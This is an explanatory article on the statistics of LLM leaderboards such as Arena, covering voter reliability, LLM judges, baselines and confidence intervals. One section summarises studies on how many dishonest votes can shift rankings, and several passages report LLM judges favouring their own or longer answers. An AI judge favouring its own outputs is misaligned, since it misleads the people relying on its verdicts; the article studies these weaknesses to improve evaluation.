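Suppose that every voter is careful, but half of them like detailed answers and choose A in 80% of battles, while the other half like short answers and choose A in only 30%. A wins 55% of battles overall, which gives it a 35-point lead, although it is 241 points ahead in the first group and 147 behind in the second. A would have the same 35-point lead if all the voters agreed it was slightly better. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of the lead more precise, but you still couldn't tell from it whether the voters agreed or were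 split.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, argue that tastes differ widely and that the overall ranking of models is a poor guide to what most individual users prefer. They used Arena votes from 2023 to calculate a separate ranking for each of 115 people who had voted in at least 25 battles. They then measured how well each ranking correlated with the overall one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.43 with online Elo and only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model.

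Much of this difference could be due to chance. The average person in the study wrote 59 different prompts, which gives about six battles for each of the 20 models. If the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, six battles give each rating a standard error of about 140 points. A personal ranking would then correlate with the true one at a little under 0.6, even if everyone had exactly the same taste. The observed correlation of 0.43 is lower, so people's tastes may really differ, but by much less than that figure alone would suggest.

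The contrast between the two methods is another sign of noise. Both used the same votes from the same people, so differences in taste can't explain why one average is ten times the other. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. A simpler explanation is that its estimates are unreliable with so few battles. A language model that has won or lost all of its battles has no finite best-fitting Bradley–Terry rating, while online Elo moves its rating only a limited distance from the starting point.

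The researchers also report that the topics people ask about and the way they write help to predict their personal rankings. This would be stronger evidence of real differences in taste, because random errors are not predictable. But since most people share some preferences, the predictions would have to be more accurate than predicting the overall ranking for everyone.

Voters do not seem to have grown more careless during 2024. More careless voting would have moved the stronger model's share of the votes toward 50%, but Chen and colleagues found that the share stayed flat, with a 95% interval that rules out a change of more than about 2 percentage points. Their result doesn't show how many votes were careless over the year.

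Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that, without voter identities, they cannot separate differences between people from one person's inconsistent choices. Arena could measure both by showing the same two answers to several people, and again later to some of them. If people repeated their own choices but disagreed with each other, the cause would be differences in taste. People who often contradicted themselves would be either choosing carelessly or judging answers too close to call.

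### Estimating each voter's reliability

A platform that knows which votes came from the same person can try to estimate how reliable that person is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, do this together with the ratings. They borrow the idea from educational testing, where a statistical model estimates how well each exam question separates strong students from weak ones. Their method, am-ELO, instead estimates how well each voter separates strong models from weak ones. The probability that voter k prefers model i to model j is:

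P = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_k(R_i − R_j)))

R_i and R_j are the models' ratings, and θ_k is the voter's reliability. The ordinary Elo formula is the same but uses one fixed θ for all voters. At that value, a voter chooses a model with a 100-point lead 64% of the time. A voter with twice that θ chooses it 76% of the time, and a voter with a θ of zero chooses either model with equal probability. A voter with a negative θ tends to choose the lower-rated model.

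The method searches for the ratings and reliabilities that together make all the votes most likely. Each vote affects the ratings in proportion to the voter's reliability, θ_k. If θ_k is negative, a vote for model i lowers that model's rating.

Reversing the whole ranking and the sign of every voter's reliability, θ, would fit the votes equally well. Liu and colleagues therefore require the reliabilities to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most voters are responsible. Without this rule, five runs from different starting points produced one ranking twice and its exact reverse three times.

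The researchers tested the method on Arena votes from April to June 2023. They kept only people with at least 50 votes, which left 42 voters and 4,321 votes on 20 models. The average squared error in predicting votes was 0.1238 for online Elo averaged over 1,000 orderings of the votes, 0.1234 for a fit to all votes at once, and 0.1208 for am-ELO. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reliability term, but the total improvement was only about 2%, and the uncertainty in each figure was about 0.003.

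They also simulated bad voters by altering the votes of up to half of the 42 people. In most of these tests, am-ELO's ranking changed only about 30% as much as the other two methods' rankings, and it identified the altered voters with a score of about 90% on a standard measure of detection accuracy. Real careless voters might be harder to find. Someone who votes at random would have a θ near zero, but even the simulated "random" voters were worse than random, with a θ clearly below zero, because the researchers always changed a vote for one model into a tie or a vote for the other.

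The main objection to am-ELO is that it measures how much voters agree with each other, not how well they judge. Suppose 70% of voters like detailed answers and choose model A over model B in 80% of battles, while 30% like short answers and choose A in only 20%. A wins 62% of battles overall and leads by 85 points. If most other models' ratings also reflect the majority's taste, the minority could get negative reliabilities despite voting carefully and consistently. Discarding or reversing their votes would raise A's lead to 241 points. The ranking would become more stable because it no longer reflected the preferences of 30% of voters.

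Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of ability is simplistic and captures mainly how well a voter distinguishes between models and agrees with other voters. They still suggest warning or excluding voters with low scores and rewarding those with high scores. Such rewards would encourage people to guess what the majority prefers instead of giving their own opinion. Testing voters on questions with a known correct answer would measure carelessness more directly, but it would not help with tasks that have no correct answer, such as writing a poem.

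Arena would also have trouble using the method widely, because the experiment required 50 votes and the average voter in the 2024 log took part in fewer than four battles.

### Battles in ordinary chats

Most Arena votes used to come from people who had chosen to compare two anonymous models. In an experiment called Battles in Direct, Arena now places battles in 10% of ordinary chats, so it also collects votes from people who came to chat with one model of their choice. These users return to their chat after voting, as Arena explained in February 2026. When Arena began to count these votes on 12 May, it planned to add those cast since March gradually over the following month.

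Asking people to vote while they use a model for their own tasks probably makes the voters more representative, since it includes people who have no particular interest in ranking models. It also provides many more votes each day, which narrows the confidence intervals. But someone interrupted in the middle of a task may not read two long answers carefully.

These users can't vote for a tie, and Arena discards the battle if they skip the vote. This tends to make the gaps between models wider than in ordinary battles, where ties narrow them. Combining the two kinds of battle could therefore slightly favor a strong model that gets an unusually large share of its votes from these users.

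Arena found that voters in these battles favored the left-hand answer. This preference has nothing to do with taste in answers, so it is one of the few direct signs of careless voting. Arena did not report the size of the effect. If the left-hand model won 52% of battles between equally good models, the cause could be that 4% of voters always chose the left and the rest judged fairly.

Arena did not explain the other bias, which favored models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. The user may have chosen the earlier model because they liked its style, which the company's other models often share, or an answer in the same style may fit the conversation better.

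The same-company advantage could distort the ranking more than the preference for the left could. If every model appears on the left half the time, a preference for the left favors no model in the long run and only slightly narrows the gaps between ratings. But people choose which models they chat with, so a popular company's models would more often continue conversations that another of its models began. The company would then gain rating points from its popularity, which Arena tries to prevent by hiding the models' names.

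Arena added two terms to the Bradley–Terry fit to correct for these biases on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. But a single same-company term makes the same correction for every company. If one company's users are especially attached to its style, part of the bias will remain.

### Votes in bad faith

Some people may also vote dishonestly to help or harm a particular model. Even a small number of such votes can change the rankings when models have similar ratings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Google and several universities who worked with Arena's developers, simulated this on past votes and estimated that about a thousand votes could change a model's rank if the site had no defenses. Moving one of the top five models by a single place took between about 160 and 3,100 votes. *Dropping Just a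 Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) cites another 2025 study, by Min and colleagues, in which a few hundred dishonest votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks.

Arena's text leaderboard has since become harder to manipulate because it has more votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. The text leaderboard now has more than five times as many votes as it had in Min and colleagues' study, so a similar change might take a few thousand dishonest votes instead of a few hundred. Leaderboards with only about 100,000 votes are much more vulnerable.

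When the researchers began working with Arena's developers, Arena already had bot protection, limits on how quickly people could vote, and a system for detecting malicious users. By January 2025 it was adding reCAPTCHA tests and logins. The developers said at the time that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

Arena added its filter for anomalous voting patterns in September 2025. Its stated aim was to exclude arbitrary votes that did not reflect the quality of the answers, so the filter also covers voters who are careless but not dishonest.

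Anomalous voters are hard to detect. In an early attempt, Chiang and colleagues compared each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flagged people whose votes differed too much to be explained by chance. They tested the method on 25 people whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 who seemed normal. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the 25 anomalous voters and wrongly flagged one normal voter. Many of those it missed behaved normally some of the time.

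A method like this could mistake unusual tastes for arbitrary votes, as am-ELO could, because someone who consistently prefers short answers may also vote differently from most people. Arena's announcement of the 2025 filter does not explain how the filter distinguishes the two. Outside researchers can't easily check, because they would need to know which votes came from the same person.

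## Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and cost money, so many researchers have a language model, called an LLM judge, decide the battles instead. An LLM judge can compare thousands of pairs of answers and give a reason for each verdict. Researchers then calculate ratings from its verdicts just as they would from human votes. But these ratings predict which answers the judge would pick, so they match Arena's ratings only if the judge's choices match people's.

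### From prompt to verdict

The judge's prompt contains the user's question, both answers, and instructions on what to compare and how to report the result. In a pairwise comparison, the judge names the better answer or declares a tie. A weak judge may answer the user's question itself instead of comparing the two answers. In *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025) avoided this by first asking the judge for a paragraph of reasoning, then using a second prompt to have it turn that reasoning into a 1 or 2 for the better answer, or a 0 for a tie.

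A judge can also score each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins. This takes fewer judgments when there are many models, since 20 models form 190 pairs but produce only 20 sets of answers to score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warns that separate scores can miss small differences and are likely to change more than pairwise results if the judge changes. Researchers can include a known solution to a question in the prompt as a reference.

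LLM judges often favor the answer they see first. Many researchers therefore run every battle twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the two verdicts conflict, the battle is a tie. Showing each pair once in random order requires half as many judgments, but the bias still decides some individual battles.

### Two studies from 2023

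The MT-Bench study was the first systematic test of this method. Six models answered 80 two-part questions, and both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged the answers. When both judges picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, while two human judges agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched pairs of models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

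When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's verdict. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

The same study tested three judges for bias. To measure position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked the judges to compare the two answers in both orders. To measure length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version.

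| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Preferred the padded list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 30% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 50% | 91% |
| Claude-v1 | 24% | 75% | 91% |

The position test was hard because the two answers were often almost equally good. The evidence on whether judges favored their own answers was inconclusive. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself.

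GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to math problems that it could solve on its own. In 20 trials on ten problems, it failed 14 times with the standard prompt. When the researchers told it to solve the problem before grading, it failed 6 times, often because it copied the mistake in the answer it was grading. It failed only 3 times when they had it solve the problem in a separate conversation and then gave it that solution as a reference.

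In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) held a tournament in which people and GPT-4 judged the same eight chatbots, including the team's own Guanaco models, on 80 prompts. They used online Elo with K = 32 and repeated the calculation over 10,000 random match orders.

| Model | Elo from people | Elo from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 (1st) | 1348 (1st) |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 (2nd) | 1022 (2nd) |
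| Guanaco-7B | 1010 (3rd) | 879 (8th) |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 (4th) | 992 (3rd) |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 (5th) | 974 (4th) |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 (6th) | 913 (6th) |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 916 (7th) | 966 (5th) |
| Bard | 909 (8th) | 902 (7th) |

Without Guanaco-7B, the two rankings would differ only in the order of Guanaco-13B and ChatGPT. The larger disagreement is over GPT-4's lead on the second-ranked model, which was 153 points when people judged and 326 when GPT-4 did. The spread among the other seven models grew only from 114 to 143 points, so GPT-4's larger lead was not just the result of wider gaps overall. GPT-4 may have favored its own answers, but it may also have noticed errors in the other answers that the human raters, who were paid online workers, had missed.

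### Biases in newer judges

Newer judges still have these biases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that read both images and text, finds that the order of the answers affects some judges much more than others. The judges were even more easily swayed by a wordier version of the same answer, and they tended to score their own answers higher. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that length bias varies between model families, so a correction designed for one family may not work for another.

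Changing the judge can produce a very different ranking. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) gives an example from Arena-Hard's leaderboard. Under one judge, Gemini-2.5 won 79% of its battles against a fixed opponent and ranked second. Under another, it won 49% and ranked eighth. Its Elo rating was 230 points above that opponent's with the first judge and 6 points below with the second. The published margins of error were only about 2 percentage points because they did not account for the choice of judge.

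### Choosing the baseline model

Comparing every pair of models is expensive, so Arena-Hard and a similar leaderboard, AlpacaEval, compare each model with one fixed baseline model. For 22 models and 750 prompts, this takes about 16,000 comparisons instead of 173,250.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of baseline affects a model ranking. The researchers had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, then used each model in turn as the baseline. They compared each resulting ranking with the same judge's ranking from all pairs and with Arena's human ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

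With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B was the best baseline. The ranking based on it had a correlation of 0.957 with the ranking from comparing all pairs of models. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with a correlation of 0.818. About 9% of pairs were in a different order with o3 as the baseline, compared with 2% with Gemma.

Correlations with the human ranking were much lower and averaged 0.48, so the two rankings agreed on 74% of pairs. One of the paper's tables gives the range for this judge as 0.32 to 0.58, and the other gives 0.37 to 0.56. The worst baseline was again o3. Comparing all pairs gave a correlation of 0.495, hardly better than the average baseline. Most of the disagreement with people therefore had causes other than the baseline, such as the judge's preferences or Arena-Hard's unusually difficult prompts.

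The best and worst baselines differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in their correlation with the human ranking, depending on which of the five judges was used. When the judges compared all pairs, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge. But the study tried 22 baselines and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst usually grows with the number of options.

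A very strong baseline works badly because it beats almost every model. If models A and B both lose to it on a prompt, that prompt doesn't show which of them is better. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models. A very weak baseline doesn't separate A and B either, since both beat it.

Suppose A leads B by 70 Elo points. Against a baseline halfway between them, A wins 55% of battles and B wins 45%. Against a baseline 400 points above that midpoint, A wins 10.9% and B wins 7.6%. Win rates near zero vary less by chance, but showing that A is better with the same confidence would still take about three times as many prompts with the stronger baseline.

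The researchers measured how often comparison with a baseline gives two models different results on the same prompt. This happened on an average of 45% of prompts with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the best baseline on this measure. They calculated that it takes 617 prompts with different results to detect that one model does better on 55% of them. The full set would then need about 1,370 prompts with o3 or 1,010 with o3 Mini, but Arena-Hard has only 750.

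They recommend comparing all pairs when there are only two or three models. To rank more models, they suggest using a baseline from the middle of the field, chosen after a small trial. Ten prompts were enough to identify the worst baselines. The baseline also has to change over time, because today's mid-ranked model will be weak once better models arrive.

### Cycles in LLM judgments

Using a single baseline also assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive. If A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, the ranking puts A above B, even if the judge would prefer B in a direct battle. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on AlpacaEval's prompts in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

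With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, verdicts on three models were inconsistent on 4% of prompts when the models clearly differed in strength and on 8% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was about 21% in both cases. A judge that tossed a coin for each battle would produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than chance.

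Much of the inconsistency came from position bias. On more than 96% of prompts, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo was much steadier, and averaging its verdicts over both orders produced 17–44% fewer cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than showing the answers in random order. But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles on prompts where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that its criteria can lead to cycles when answers are about equally good.

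Adding a checklist of criteria to the judge's prompt slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

Most cycles disappeared when results were averaged. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle in their overall win rates. The win rates still did not fit perfectly on one scale. GPT-4-Turbo drew even with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have done the same. It won 72% of the time, a difference of 33 Elo points. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the baseline, only 20% kept the same rank throughout.

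One recommendation is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. With 20 models, an odd result against one opponent then affects only one of a model's 19 matchups. The cycles remain, but no single opponent determines the ranking.

Using a tournament instead of a single baseline raised the Kendall correlation with Arena's human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863, so 177 of the 190 pairs were in the same order instead of 173. Both figures include a correction for answer length. That correction made a bigger difference than the tournament, since the single-baseline correlation was only 0.632 without it. Some of the improvement from the correction was to be expected, because the researchers compared the results with Arena's style-controlled ranking.

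A round-robin requires more comparisons for each new model as a leaderboard grows, because the model has to meet all the others. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons and works like a binary search. A new model first meets one from the middle of the ranking, and the results determine whether its next opponent is stronger or weaker. On a leaderboard of 20 models, it needs about five opponents instead of 19, and the correlation with the human ranking was almost the same as for a full round-robin.

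### Matching the human scale

A judge can rank models in nearly the same order as people do and still get the gaps between their ratings wrong. Kargi and Salinas studied this problem with eight judges and 55 models from Arena. Each judge decided about 25,000 battles, so each model appeared about 900 times. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on adherence to the instructions, helpfulness, factuality, completeness, clarity and fluency. The researchers then averaged the score differences over these six criteria and both presentation orders to get one number per battle.

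The first test used the standard method, which counts any lead in the score as a full win, and compared each model's estimated rating from the judge's battles with its rating from human votes. The judge and human voters agreed 72–78% of the time when both picked a winner, but only 44–49% of the time when ties were included. The rankings matched much more closely, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.98, because errors in individual battles largely cancel out.

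The ratings themselves were off by an average of 46 points. All eight judges tended to rate strong models too high and weak models too low. Kargi and Salinas found that biases toward position, length and the judge's own style did not explain this pattern. They attributed it mainly to the standard method, which counts a 9–8 win the same as an 8–2 win.

For example, suppose a judge puts A half a point ahead of B in 80% of battles and half a point behind in the other 20%. The standard method gives A a lead of 241 Elo points. But people agree with a judge's choice only about half the time when the score difference is very small, compared with 85% of the time when it is more than 4 points. The researchers therefore replaced each verdict with the probability that a person would prefer A:

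P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

Here, s is A's score minus B's, and β is a constant for each judge, estimated from human votes on models other than the one being tested. For the judge Qwen3.5-27B, β is 0.60, so a half-point lead in score gives a 57% chance of winning and a 6-point lead gives 97%. In the example, A's average chance of winning is about 54%, and its Elo lead shrinks to 31 points.

The rest of the Bradley–Terry fit stays the same. The table shows the average error in Elo points for five of the eight judges and the width of a 90% interval around a new model's rating.

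| Judge | Error, standard method | Error, calibrated | 90% interval, standard method | 90% interval, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.4 | 17.1 | 261 | 78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4 | 14.4 | 244 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.0 | 13.6 | 212 | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.9 | 24.5 | 249 | 133 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.5 | 16.7 | 132 | 78 |

Across all eight judges, calibration reduced the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 points. It hardly changed the order of the models.

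The intervals cover the remaining gap between judge-based and human-based ratings. An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow, because it accounts only for the limited number of battles and not for errors that the judge repeats in every sample. Kargi and Salinas instead used conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval based on the size of the method's errors in earlier cases.

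They took 27 models that had both kinds of rating. For each one, they divided the gap between its two ratings by the standard error of the judge-based rating, which they estimated by resampling its battles. For a 90% interval, they multiplied a new model's standard error by the 26th smallest of these ratios. If that ratio is 3 and the standard error is 13 points, the interval extends 39 points either side of the model's judge-based rating.

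If new models resemble the earlier ones, the intervals should contain the human ratings of at least 90% of them on average. In a test on the other 28 models, the calibrated intervals contained the human rating 92–96% of the time. A new kind of model or a different mix of prompts could make the intervals unreliable. Calibration also does not remove a judge's bias toward models from its own family.

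### Do verdicts reflect correct answers?

People's votes are an imperfect standard because voters also overlook errors. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) instead used questions with known answers, from five benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, math and reasoning. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write their own answers. The judge saw two answers but no answer key, and chose the one it rated more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' accuracy.

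On four of the five benchmarks, the small judge gpt-oss-20b ranked 6–9% of pairs of models in a different order from their accuracy. On the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, it put 80% of the pairs in the right order, even though it answered just 4.9% of the questions correctly itself. When the researchers asked it to mark each answer as correct or incorrect, the resulting ranking had only 62% of pairs in the right order.

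A weak judge's mistakes, like those of careless voters, narrow the gaps between models without changing their order, unless the mistakes favor particular models. Suppose model A answers 50% of questions correctly and model B answers 40%, independently of each other. Then only A is right on 30% of questions, and only B is right on 20%. On the other 50%, both are right or both are wrong, and the judge picks a winner at random. With a perfect judge, A wins 55% of battles. If the judge picks the right answer only 60% of the time when just one model is right, A wins 51%. The weak judge still ranks A first, but it needs many more battles to do so reliably.

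Marking answers individually sometimes worked as well as comparing them in pairs, or better. For o3, whose accuracy on SimpleQA was 59.3%, the two methods worked about equally well. One of the study's four weak judges, gemma-3-27b-it, did better when it marked answers individually.

In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. The more accurate model still tended to win these, partly because weaker models more often repeated themselves after giving their final answer. To test the effect of this repetition, which they call "echo", the researchers added it to 500 pairs of answers. When both answers were right or both were wrong, adding echo to the first answer reduced its chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was right, echo had no clear effect.

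The judge therefore ranked models correctly partly because weaker models tended to write messier answers. Messiness would not help it distinguish between models that all write cleanly. Correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for models from its own family made little difference to the rankings, but the researchers did not test models trained to win such comparisons. They also asked judges only about correctness, so the study provides little evidence about whether judges can choose the better poem or the more useful advice.

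### Arena's AutoEvals

Arena launched AutoEvals, its own automated ratings, on 30 July 2026 (*Product Changelog*, 2026). AutoEvals uses a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Arena trained the model on millions of votes from its site to predict people's preferences. Arena reports that the text version predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose LLM judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

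To rate a new model, Arena takes prompts and answers from its battles. The new model answers the same prompts, and each of its answers replaces one of the original two. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference between the scores into a probability that a voter would prefer the new model's answer. A narrow lead counts for less than a wide one, as in Kargi and Salinas's method. Arena then combines these results with the human votes on other models and calculates the ratings as usual.

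This takes less than an hour, while collecting human votes takes days. Arena labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted. The system covers text, images and code.

Arena tested AutoEvals by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to rate models released later. Its ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with those from human votes. AutoEvals picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

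This is strong evidence that AutoEvals can predict Arena's ratings, but the predictions may repeat voters' mistakes. If voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a plain correct one, an accurate reward model will score the wrong answer higher. Arena also has to keep training the reward model on new votes, because people's expectations change and the differences between models become harder to see.

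### When a judge can replace people

LLM judges are most useful for comparing models that clearly differ. A developer with 30 trial versions of a model can use one to discard the weakest, and a leaderboard can publish an early estimate before people have voted. Judges are less useful for ordering the leading models. The top ten on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 were within 26 points of each other, while even the narrowest intervals in Kargi and Salinas's study were 74 points wide on average. AutoEvals is more precise, but many gaps between the top models are smaller than the 10 points at which it becomes reliable.

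Human votes are also still needed when a rating is meant to measure what people prefer. AutoEvals and the calibration by Kargi and Salinas can both work without votes on the new model, but they depend on votes people have already cast on many other models.

Better models generally make better judges. Ramaswamy and colleagues had 24 models judge 2,800 pairs of answers and measured how consistently each judge favored the same model when comparing two models. If a judge chooses one of the two with probability p, its consistency is 1 − 4p(1 − p). A judge that prefers the same model 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that does so 60% of the time scores 0.04.

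This score had a correlation of 0.91 with the judge's own Elo rating on Arena and predicted that rating with an average error of 35 points, so it could be used to estimate how good a model is without any human votes. But among the strongest judges the correlation was only 0.12, so it can't separate the best models. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by always choosing the longer answer.

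The SimpleQA result shows that a judge can rank models with more knowledge than it has, as long as better models tend to give answers that look better to the judge. This stops working when the answers differ only in ways the judge can't check. For example, if two models each write a long mathematical proof and only one is valid, a judge that can't follow either proof will have to choose by clarity, length or style. Its verdict will be a guess if the proofs look equally good, and the model that writes invalid proofs will rank higher if its proofs usually look better.

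Evaluators can postpone this problem by using a better judge, but no stronger model is available to judge the strongest one. They can use a weaker model or let the strongest model judge its own answers, which it may favor. For some tasks, they can instead run the code or check the proof with a computer.

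## How stable the ratings are

A model's rating can change from one week to the next even if the model hasn't. Some of this change is due to chance, because the leaderboard has a limited number of votes and every model's answers vary at random. Ratings also change because models join and leave the leaderboard, users ask different questions, and Arena revises its method. More votes reduce the effect of chance, but they don't make an old score comparable with one that Arena calculated differently.

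### How many votes a gap needs

A 10-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.44%. To establish that lead at the 95% level, a leaderboard needs a margin of error on the win rate below 1.44 percentage points. For two closely matched models, the margin is about 0.98/√n, where n is the number of battles between them that had a winner. The leaderboard therefore needs about 4,600 such battles.

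Even that many votes may not be enough. If the true win rate is 51.4%, the observed rate will fall below it about half the time, and the result will then be inconclusive. Detecting the lead 80% of the time takes about twice as many votes.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate | Votes to establish it if the observed gap is exact | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 18,500 | 37,900 |
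| 10 points | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 1,160 | 2,370 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 180 | 380 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 45 | 90 |

Halving the rating gap between two models quadruples the number of decisive votes needed to tell them apart. Collecting those votes takes a larger number of battles, because some end without a winner. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes on Arena's text leaderboard, but only 3,309 in the version that leaves out ties. At that rate, getting 4,600 decisive votes would take about 6,000 battles.

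Two leading models also fight most of their battles against other models. If the two never meet, and each faces only evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already well known, they need about 9,300 decisive votes each to establish a 10-point gap. In total, that is four times as many votes as they would need in direct battles, though the votes also help to rate the opponents.

### Two ways to calculate an interval

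Until July 2025, Arena calculated its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. A computer draws N votes at random from a set of N votes, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some votes appear several times in the new set and others not at all. It fits the ratings to this new set, then repeats the process many times. If a model's rating falls between 1515 and 1525 in 95% of the repeats, its interval is 1520 ±5.

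This takes a lot of computation, because every repeat requires a new fit of the whole leaderboard. On 23 July 2025 Arena replaced it with a formula based on the central limit theorem, which says that the sum of many small random effects tends to follow a bell curve. With enough votes, the errors in Bradley–Terry ratings do so too, and a single fit is enough to estimate how wide the curve is. The standard formula is:

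V = H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

The matrix H measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the ratings move away from the best fit. G measures how much individual votes pull the ratings in different directions. The diagonal of V gives the variance of each model's rating, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rating. Arena compared the two methods and found their intervals very close.

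For a model whose battles are all decisive and against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are well established, the formula reduces to ±681/√n Elo points. This simple version gives margins close to those on the leaderboard. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 ±10 with 4,255 votes in the last week of November, and the simple version gives ±10.4. For Gemini 4 Argon, which had 28,856 votes, it gives ±4.0, and the published figure is ±5.

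A 95% interval should miss the true score one time in twenty, so on a leaderboard of 427 models, about 21 true scores would lie outside their intervals even if every assumption behind the formula held. The intervals also don't account for errors that more votes wouldn't correct, such as a shared preference among voters for confident answers.

### Rank spread

Arena sorts models by score and gives each a different rank, even when the votes don't clearly show which is better. Next to each rank, the site lists the rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank the model could hold given all the confidence intervals. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

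The table applies these rules to the top four scores from the last week of November 2026.

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ±10 | 1517–1537 | 1–4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ±5 | 1515–1525 | 1–4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ±8 | 1504–1520 | 1–10 |
| Muse Wonder | 1512 ±6 | 1506–1518 | 1–8 |

Carbon's best rank is 1 because no model's interval lies entirely above its own. Its worst rank is 4 because the intervals of Argon, Neon and Muse Wonder all extend above 1517, the bottom of Carbon's interval, so any of the four could be the best model. Muse Wonder's interval passes 1517 by only one point, so unrounded scores could give a slightly different result.

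Further down the ranking, the models' ratings are closer together and their rank spreads are wider. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 24th in mid-November with a rating of 1485 ±10, and its rank spread ran from 9th to 50th.

Votes can separate two models even when their intervals overlap. Argon leads Muse Wonder by 8 points. If the errors in their scores are independent, the margin of error for the gap is √(5² + 6²), or 7.8 points, so the votes barely establish Argon's lead. The rank spread does not reflect this because it allows for the unlikely case in which one model is at the bottom of its interval while the other is at the top.

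Arena's definition of a tie is looser still, since two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1507 ±6. Only Carbon and Argon had intervals entirely above its own, so its best rank was 3. Carbon's worst rank was 4, so the two count as tied even though their score intervals don't overlap. Scores and their intervals are therefore a better way to compare two particular models.

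### Removing a handful of votes

A confidence interval shows how much the ratings might vary if Arena collected a new random set of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Jenny Huang and colleagues tested a worst case by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the ranking. They found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in 100,000, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena.

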